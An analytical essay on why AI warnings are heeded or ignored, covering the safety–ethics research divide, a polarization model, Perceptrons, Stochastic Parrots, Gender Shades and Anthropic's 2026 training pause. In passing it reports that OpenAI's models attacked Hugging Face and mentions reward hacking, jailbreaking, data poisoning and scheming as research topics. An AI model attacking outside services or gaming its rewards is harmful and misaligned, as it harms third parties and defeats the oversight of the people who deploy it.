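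People who work with the newest models seem to find the danger more plausible than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research, which could let AI improve itself faster and faster, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see stronger systems sooner, which could explain the difference, but they also have a professional interest in believing that their systems are very important. Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts predictions of doom, accepts that programs can now improve their own code but says this doesn't show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

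Researchers now disagree much less about capabilities. The academic who had been at Asilomar in 2017 attended another AI safety meeting in October 2026, and writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers will confidently say AI won't manage soon. Some of them say AI will surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they seem to live as they did before.

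## Whether research camps filter out each other's warnings

Some of the sharpest critics of the extinction warning have spent their careers warning about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, attacked the letter. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that they agreed with several of its recommendations and had proposed some themselves, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points.

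The four seem to have discounted the letter because of its source, since they rejected it even though they partly agreed with it. But they also objected to its content, because they thought it steered public debate towards imaginary machines. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that the exchange drew wider attention to tensions between AI ethics and AI safety, which they describe as overlapping communities.

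### The complaint on each side

Ethics researchers mainly complain that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already causes, which fall most heavily on marginalised groups. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, who include the Musk Foundation. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four write that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They want regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

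Safety researchers reply that the harm they fear would be far worse. Silva (2026), a critic of the safety camp, quotes two examples in *Whose Safety?*. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that smarter machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2023) gives the reason for looking beyond existing systems. AI systems at the time posed limited dangers because they understood the world poorly and controlled little of it, but other teams were working to change both.

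The safety side also complains that ethics critiques are hard to turn into engineering. A demand for justice or inclusivity may be right, but it doesn't specify what a programmer should change in a model's design or training.

Tegmark's remark is true but proves little, because the effort a danger deserves also depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can reduce it. The complaint about distraction is partly testable. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent and nearly quadrupled in number, from 318 papers to 1,213. Safety research didn't visibly crowd out ethics research at these conferences, although ethics might have grown faster without it. The figures don't cover grants, jobs or politicians' time.

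The same data count against the complaint about engineering, at least for conference papers, since 69 per cent of the ethics papers used automated measurements. Few of the safety papers concerned catastrophe. About 72 per cent of the 2,182 papers dealt with interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, and only 28 were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. However, safety researchers often publish such work outside conferences.

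### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed evidence that the camps are separate comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

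The keywords determined each paper's label. Roytburg and Miller gave every paper a score:

$$s = \frac{\text{safety terms matched}}{\text{safety terms matched} + \text{ethics terms matched}}$$

A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between means mixed. Authors were scored the same way, based on all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same camp.

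They compared this figure with two null models, artificial networks that show what chance would produce. One keeps the real network but shuffles the labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of collaborators but changes who those collaborators are. The real network was significantly more divided than either, so the sizes of the camps and a few prolific authors can't explain the result.

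But the null models leave a duller explanation open. An author's label depends on the papers they have written, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match even if nobody cares about camps. Suppose every author has written three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and we label authors by the majority. If two authors share a safety paper and no others, each has a 3 in 4 chance of getting the safety label. The chance that their labels match is then

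$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 62.5\%$$

Shuffled labels would match only half the time, so the comparison would point to two camps where none existed. This kind of effect could account for some of the 83.1 per cent, but probably not all.

The figure is also harder to interpret because 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers are mixed, and they are the most likely people to connect the camps. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be purely about both subjects. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, the result would therefore have been 100 per cent. Their percentages fit together only if there were two groups, so they seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side. The result means that people who do mostly one kind of work tend to write with others who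 do the same, not that four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work on only one subject.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. Their detailed results are about authors, not papers, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so it mostly reflects how research networks work in general. Within the safety camp, *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 papers, also found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the camp.

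Distances between researchers also suggest a milder divide. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected this way to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

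### Who refers to whom

Co-authorship does not show which researchers read or believe each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring whether warnings reach the other camp. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, and used a language model to check whether each one referred to the other field. Seventy-five per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers did not.

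The model also scored how much each paper discussed the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. It rated 95.4 per cent of papers low on both. Only 59 papers did both substantially, and 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be in this last group (1.5 per cent against 0.3). These small counts are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and agreement improved after they read its explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

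Even the hostile papers may not disagree much about facts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model to record the positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, only 1.4 per cent rejected a risk or remedy outright, while 26 per cent accepted it with conditions. The camps seem to argue more about which dangers should come first and how to describe them than about whether they exist.

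As with Cardon's map of symbolic and neural-network research, some of this separation probably reflects differences in subject matter rather than filtering. Counting references only among papers on a shared topic, such as whether benchmarks measure what people think they do, would be more informative. Researchers in both camps doubt that they do. Some ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and some safety researchers found that a tool for detecting truthfulness inside a network might instead be detecting whether a sentence contains a "not".

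AI researchers in general have also come to read less widely. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Ethics researchers draw more on the social sciences and humanities, so this change may have made their warnings less likely to reach engineers, even if no one was hostile to them.

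### How people who share evidence can stay divided

Camps can form even among people who want the truth, share the same values and see all the same evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall demonstrated this with a simulation in *Scientific Polarization* (2017). Their motivating example was a long dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on each side can read the other side's studies but don't trust them.

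In the simulation, scientists choose between an old method that works half the time and a new one that, as far as they know, could be slightly better or slightly worse. The new method is better. Each scientist has a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely they think it is that the new method is better. Those at 0.5 or above try the new method and report the results to everyone. The rest keep using the old method, which produces no evidence about the new one.

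Suppose a scientist hears a report of evidence $E$ for the hypothesis $H$ that the new method is better. If she isn't sure the report is sound, she can use Jeffrey's rule, which averages what she would believe if $E$ had happened and if it hadn't:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\neg E)$$

Her confidence in the report depends on the distance $d$ between her credence and the sender's:

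$$P_{\text{new}}(E) = 1 - \min(1, md)\,\big(1 - P(E)\big)$$

The number $m$ controls how quickly trust falls with distance. Substituting the second equation into the first and simplifying gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H) + w\,\big[P(H \mid E) - P(H)\big], \qquad w = \max(0,\, 1 - md)$$

She moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards what she would believe if she trusted the report completely, and she ignores the report when $md$ reaches 1.

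For example, suppose $m$ is 2 and the new method works 60 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. An advocate tries it ten times and succeeds seven times, which is about five times as likely if the method is better than if it is worse. The advocate then gets the same result again.

| | Advocate | Mild sceptic | Firm sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
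| After the first report | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| After the second report | 0.97 | just over 0.50 | 0.27 |

With full trust, the firm sceptic would have moved from 0.20 to 0.56 after the first report. But the advocate was 0.4 away, so $w$ was only 0.2 and the sceptic moved to 0.27. The gap then grew to 0.61, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the firm sceptic ignored all the advocate's later reports. The mild sceptic started only slightly closer but became willing to try the new method.

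Disagreement becomes stable when some scientists are almost certain that the new method is better and all the others have credences that are at or below 0.5 and at least $1/m$ lower. This can happen only if $m$ is greater than 1. If $m$ is 1.1, a sceptic can be beyond persuasion only if their credence starts below about a tenth. If $m$ is exactly 1, everyone eventually agrees, but it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in stable disagreement, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on the wrong answer, though these percentages depend on the settings chosen.

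O'Connor and Weatherall don't conclude that scientists should trust everyone. Tobacco companies once funded misleading research on smoking, and scientists who believed it would have done worse than those who discounted it. One of O'Connor and Weatherall's suggestions is to have a neutral group review the evidence, because each side may trust people whose views are closer to its own. In the example, the mild sceptic can be the neutral reviewer. The two sceptics' beliefs differ by only 0.23, so if the mild sceptic tries the method and also has seven successes, the firm sceptic gives the report more than half weight, and the firm sceptic's belief rises to 0.48.

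In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a later model by the same pair, scientists hold several beliefs, and their trust in each other depends on all of them. They can then split into factions whose members agree across separate questions. For instance, an ethics researcher who rejects the safety camp's philosophy might also discount its measurements of how easily a chatbot's safeguards fail, although the two are unrelated.

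### Loyalty or a division of labour

These models only partly fit the AI camps. In the original model, everyone hears all the evidence and tries to answer the same question. Safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions, and many may never see the other camp's results.

Much of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research looks like a division of labour. An essay reprinted by OODA Loop calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical, and the history supports this, because the two fields did not begin as one community. Safety research grew largely out of philosophical worries about superintelligence, and ethics research out of studies of systems already in use.

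The camps also rely on different kinds of evidence, as Silva found.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Analyse a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
| Conduct studies with people | 1% | 11% |
| Use evidence from audits | 0.4% | 5% |
| Mention harm to people or groups in the abstract | 11% | 78% |

Safety researchers who ignore an interview study may distrust the method rather than the ethics researchers who used it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both camps and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Those with a technical background tended to value research on people less, and collaborated across disciplines less often. Yet several technical interviewees criticised their own field for reducing harm to a single score. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for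 both camps, so researchers who never mix with the other side are probably underrepresented.

Division of labour is a weak reason for one camp to overlook faults that the other finds in its work. Developers use filters and extra training to stop language models from producing toxic text. Several studies between 2020 and 2025 found that these safety measures harm some racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers had measured these failures and presented some of them at mainstream conferences. But Silva found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

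Silva argues that this follows from the safety camp's intellectual roots, which Silva traces to eugenics, and from an idea of humanity that excludes Black people. The counts can't establish that, because they would look much the same if safety researchers had simply defined their subject narrowly, and someone could improve a filter without mentioning race in a paper's abstract. But whatever the cause, the counts do suggest that a relevant warning reached few of the people who could have used it.

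### Warnings that crossed over

That warning did reach some people outside the ethics conferences. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind repeated it in a 2021 survey of language model risks, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote. Two companies have also included related concerns in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers would make a developer act. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA's also covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

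The model card may be the most successful case of one camp adopting another's idea. It is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because developers were releasing models without this information. Leading companies now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, and use them to report safety tests for problems such as reward hacking. The proposal gave engineers something specific to produce, and Mitchell and Gebru, both ethics researchers, already worked at Google, which built models itself.

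Ideas have also moved the other way. Papers at ethics conferences now deal with jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and the poisoning of training data, which mainly security and safety researchers once studied. The camps' work overlaps most often on value alignment. Safety researchers developed ways to train a model on people's preferences, and some ethics researchers use these methods to ask whose preferences should count. Others object that no single target can represent people who disagree about values. None of the 59 papers that bridge the fields address technical robustness, although about 20 per cent of the disengaged papers do.

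According to Bo and colleagues, the safety camp has also broadened in response to its critics, for example by adopting system safety, which studies the organisations and people around a machine as well as the machine itself. Shalaleh Rismani, one of Bo's co-authors, helped bring in that approach. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher with a post at Google DeepMind, also connects the two camps. People like them resemble the mild sceptic in the simulation, because each side has enough in common with them to keep listening. They may also succeed simply because they know both literatures and can explain each camp's work to the other.

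Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but warn that forcing the camps together could weaken useful differences. Separate camps also judge more independently, so it is stronger evidence when both conclude, for example, that a benchmark is misleading. The agreement over the pause letter was weaker evidence because the letter cited the paper whose authors had already made some of its recommendations.

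## How laboratories and funders responded when their interests were at stake

A researcher loses almost nothing by ignoring a rival camp's paper, but people who fund research or sell AI products have more to gain or lose from a warning. If their interests explain which warnings they heed, they should respond readily to a warning that hurts a competitor or has a cheap remedy, and resist one that threatens their main business. The stakes differed widely in the four cases below.

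| Warning | Who had to respond | What heeding it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| *Perceptrons* (1969): simple neural networks have severe limits | Funders and symbolic AI researchers | Nothing, and it would free money for symbolic AI |
| "Stochastic Parrots" (2021): language models may be too big | Google and other developers | A great deal, if they gave up building larger models |
| "Gender Shades" (2018): software that guesses sex from a photograph often fails on darker-skinned women | Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Some new data and retraining |
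| Extinction risk, as company leaders now describe it | Anthropic and its competitors | Possibly their lead, if they slow down alone |

### What the theorems in *Perceptrons* covered

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. The perceptron was a simple neural network that learned to sort pictures by adjusting its weights after each mistake. In a passage that the Open University reprints, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

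Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to establish what such a machine could compute. In the simplest case, a perceptron looks at two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to 1 if dark and 0 if light, and fires when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. Suppose it should fire when exactly one pixel is dark. Its weights and threshold must then satisfy

$$\theta \ge 0, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

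But if both weights are greater than $\theta$, their sum is greater than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$ because $\theta$ isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, however long the training.

Rosenblatt's machines also had detectors between the pixels and the adjustable weights, each responding to a fixed pattern in some of the pixels. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of dark pixels is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to every pixel, which means all 400 on a 20-by-20 grid. They also proved that determining whether a figure is all in one piece requires at least one detector connected to a number of pixels that keeps growing with the picture. A perceptron whose detectors each covered only a few nearby pixels therefore couldn't do either job on large pictures.

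These proofs don't apply to networks with more layers of adjustable weights. The two-pixel problem, for instance, needs only two extra units, one that detects whether either pixel is dark and one that detects whether both are. The output then fires if either pixel is dark but not both. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a dependable way to train the units in the middle. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would prove "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

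### How a narrow proof became a general verdict

Many AI researchers nonetheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) tried to explain why. He started from Collins's view that evidence alone can't settle a scientific dispute, and argued that one side wins by gathering more allies and resources than the other can match. After that, "time runs against the losers", who either accept the winners' view or carry on in isolation, while newcomers learn the winners' version as fact.

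In a 1996 article, Olazaran traced the sweeping interpretation of *Perceptrons* to the rise of symbolic AI. By the late 1960s the symbolic camp had its own institutions, leaders and funding, and a proof that the main alternative was hopeless helped to justify them. Minsky led AI research at MIT, which depended on the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a Navy official told Olazaran that ARPA's support for symbolic AI was much larger than the Navy's support for Rosenblatt. Papert later conceded that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had minded how much money and effort was going into neural networks.

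Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before turning to symbols, so rivalry wasn't his only reason for doubting them. Olazaran also goes too far when he writes that technical superiority can't explain who won, since the controversy itself decides what counts as superior. Whether a network learns a task doesn't depend on the controversy. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that does train the middle layers, and interest in neural networks soon revived. Symbolic AI had far more money and prestige at the time, so if allies and resources settled everything, neural networks would not have recovered. Olazaran did his American interviews in 1989, at the height of this revival, when people had good reason to remember the book as unfair.

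### How much harm the book did

The Open University points out that funders cut much more than perceptron research, although people often credit *Perceptrons* with ending the generous funding for neural networks. Some leading groups had also left the field before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to filters for electronic signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute to symbolic methods for controlling a robot. On this account, the field had stalled because nobody could train a network with several layers, and the book explained a failure that people could already see.

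Minsky and Papert may still have influenced the researchers who left the field before *Perceptrons* came out, because their arguments had circulated in talks and drafts for years. The later neglect is harder to excuse. Paul Werbos described a way to train multilayer networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and hardly anyone took it up for about a decade. People still disagree about whether the computers of the time could have trained networks large enough to be useful. *Perceptrons* probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had started without it.

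The response reached the highest grade, "acted on", because researchers changed subject and money went elsewhere. The losses fell on neural network researchers, who had little say in the matter, and not on the symbolic camp or its funders. The response fits the interests explanation well and the evidence explanation badly, because it went far beyond what the theorems proved. But Minsky's standing was also very high, and the same few people had the prestige, the money and the motive, so this case can't separate the effect of standing from that of interests.

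### Google's objections to "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru had high standing at Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team, but it didn't help her when she criticised a technology the company was starting to depend on. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?". MIT Technology Review (2020), which got a draft from Bender, reported that the paper set out risks of large language models, including the energy and money used in training, training sets too big for anyone to check for prejudice, and fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

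Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the possible downsides. But Google was already using a language model in its search engine. In November a manager told her that product leaders and others considered the paper unacceptable, and gave her about a week to act.

Dean objected that Gebru had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although internal review takes two weeks (AI News, 2021). He also wrote in an email to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research" on how far people had already reduced the problems it described (Fortune, 2020).

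The complaint about content had some merit. The paper repeated a well-known estimate of the carbon emissions from developing one language model. In 2021 Dean and several colleagues calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centres. But conference reviewers or a later paper can correct such a mistake, and it hardly justifies withdrawing the work.

The complaint about timing is weaker. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the usual practice, Google applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised an important product, as we would expect if it was protecting its interests.

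Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. In another Fortune (2020) report, she says Google fired her after she sent colleagues an email accusing it of paying lip service to diversity, while Dean says she offered to resign and the company accepted. She had told her managers that she would leave at a later date unless they met certain conditions, so both accounts could describe the same exchange. Because the email was about diversity, language models may not have been the only reason she left. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her message, in which she warned that writing more documents "will tire you out but no one will listen". She recommended outside pressure, citing the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had forced technology companies to report their diversity figures.

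### What became of the paper's recommendations

The attempt to stop the paper made it famous. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter, MIT Technology Review reported. Tech Brew (2021) reported that searches for "large language models" rose from 0 to 100 in the week after Gebru announced her departure, presumably on a relative scale with 100 as the peak. The paper appeared at a conference the following March and now has thousands of citations. Many of them must reflect the growth of research on language models, and some must reflect the scandal, so the count is a poor measure of how many people the paper persuaded.

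Its recommendations fared very differently from one another.

| Recommendation | What developers have done since |
|---|---|
| Weigh the financial and environmental costs before building | Made models more efficient, but also trained much larger ones |
| Choose and document training data carefully | Filtered their data more, but often disclosed less about it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details |
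| Consider who might be affected before starting | Published risk assessments, usually for models they had already decided to build |
| Pursue research that doesn't depend on ever larger models | Built some smaller models, but spent most of their money on scale |
| Develop watermarks for synthetic text and images | Built several, including Google's SynthID |

The developers mostly adopted the recommendations that were cheap or useful to them anyway. The one that most affected their business was to look beyond ever larger models, and they did the opposite. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic alone had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. The warning as a whole rates "acknowledged" and "researched", but only its less expensive recommendations rate "acted on".

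The developers may still have been right to build larger models, which can now do far more than the "parrot" in the paper's title suggests. But the paper's concerns about cost and prejudice don't depend on that comparison.

AI News reported that Google's treatment of the messenger led other prominent AI experts to leave and badly damaged its reputation among ethics researchers. In February 2023, Google's shares lost 100 billion dollars of value in a day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in a promotional video. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) connects criticism of Bard's reportedly rushed launch with the earlier dispute. But investors were presumably worried that Google was falling behind its competitors, which gave the company a reason to build better models quickly rather than to reconsider building them.

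### Naming the companies that did badly

Gebru had also worked on a much more successful warning. In "Gender Shades" (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, tested software that labels faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used photographs they had collected of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs mislabelled at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing them, much as security researchers do when they find a flaw in a product.

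Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the three companies from the first audit and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

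The three companies that the first audit named cut their errors on this group by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, Raji and Buolamwini found, and they did so within seven months. FedScoop describes Amazon and Kairos as "a kind of control group". For a proper comparison, though, one would need to know how much the unnamed companies had improved over the same period:

$$\text{effect of naming} = \text{fall in error at named companies} - \text{fall in error at unnamed companies}$$

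Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so we don't know how much those companies' error rates had changed. If every company's error rate would have fallen by 10 points anyway, naming would account for falls of about 8 to 20 points instead of 18 to 30. The companies also weren't a random sample, and IBM ended up closer to Kairos than to Microsoft. Developers who knew the benchmark could have tuned their software to it. Still, improvements this large and this fast are hard to attribute to ordinary progress, especially when two competitors still had such high error rates.

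Amazon and Kairos had the same public evidence from "Gender Shades" as everyone else that such software might fail on darker-skinned women, and they could have tested their own products, but no one had published results that named them. This suggests that companies respond most to a measurement when it also embarrasses them, though separating the effect of the measurement from that of the embarrassment would require an experiment in which some companies received their results privately.

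The messengers' standing explains little about how the companies responded. Buolamwini was a student, as was Deborah Raji, who led the second audit, although MIT's name must have helped them get press coverage. Gebru offers a better comparison because she worked on both "Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots." She was at Microsoft when she helped expose a fault in its software, and the company fixed it. Two years later, with a higher reputation, she lost her job at Google over a paper that included no new product tests. The remedy in 2018 was to collect more varied photographs and retrain a minor service, whereas the 2020 paper questioned a technology that Google was building into its main source of income.

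"Gender Shades" therefore counts as "acted on", though acting on it required little of the companies. They only had to improve accuracy, which left open the harder question of whether anyone should sell such software to the police. When the second audit named Amazon, the company disputed the method and kept selling face recognition to police forces. It suspended those sales in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence. The suspension seems to have resulted from outside pressure of the kind Gebru later recommended, rather than from the audit's measurements.

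### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model. He had led the *Concrete Problems* group ten years earlier and now runs a company that has to heed such warnings. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and would give Anthropic time to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

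In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for going slower for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly building its own next generation, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a call to slow down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

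Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The delay gives everybody else much less extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. Lifland was more positive about another of Amodei's promises, although he wants a full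 pause and might be expected to belittle a short one. Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the complete automation of that research by about two weeks.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can matter a lot to a company racing its competitors but barely change the date when some company builds a dangerous system. Lifland's figure also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights, better security could be worth far more than three days.

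Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was less patient. He had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors rewarded caution, because Nolan also reports a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which could also have moved the price. The company's prospectus had already disclosed that it put off training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*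 (2026). If this was the same delay, investors had known about it since at least the day the shares began trading.

Anthropic's response therefore rates as "acted on", and it involved some sacrifice, but the action is very small compared with the danger Amodei describes. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was safety-washing, since the company might have just finished one round of training and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

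### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have made the same accusation about company leaders' warnings in general. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions. Talk of extinction might advertise the product by implying that software capable of killing everyone is also capable of running a business. It might distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. Or it might persuade governments to pass rules that only large companies can meet.

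Alexander thinks all three claims are clearly false. His best evidence is that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, for example, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. People with no product to advertise are worried too, and some have given up a lot of money to say so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing shares worth about $2 million.

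Alexander also cites a 2024 AI Impacts survey in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The figure is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the companies. The median was 5 per cent in 2023, but one version of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in 2022, so the apparent sharp rise is poor evidence that concern has grown.

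The prospectus also counts against the advertising theory. If Anthropic talked about extinction to impress investors, a document written for investors would be an obvious place to do it. Yet Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in the prospectus, and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This evidence isn't conclusive, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and investors can read Amodei's essays.

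In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale of shares. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, but Karpf doubts they would stay independent without a government behind them. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one.

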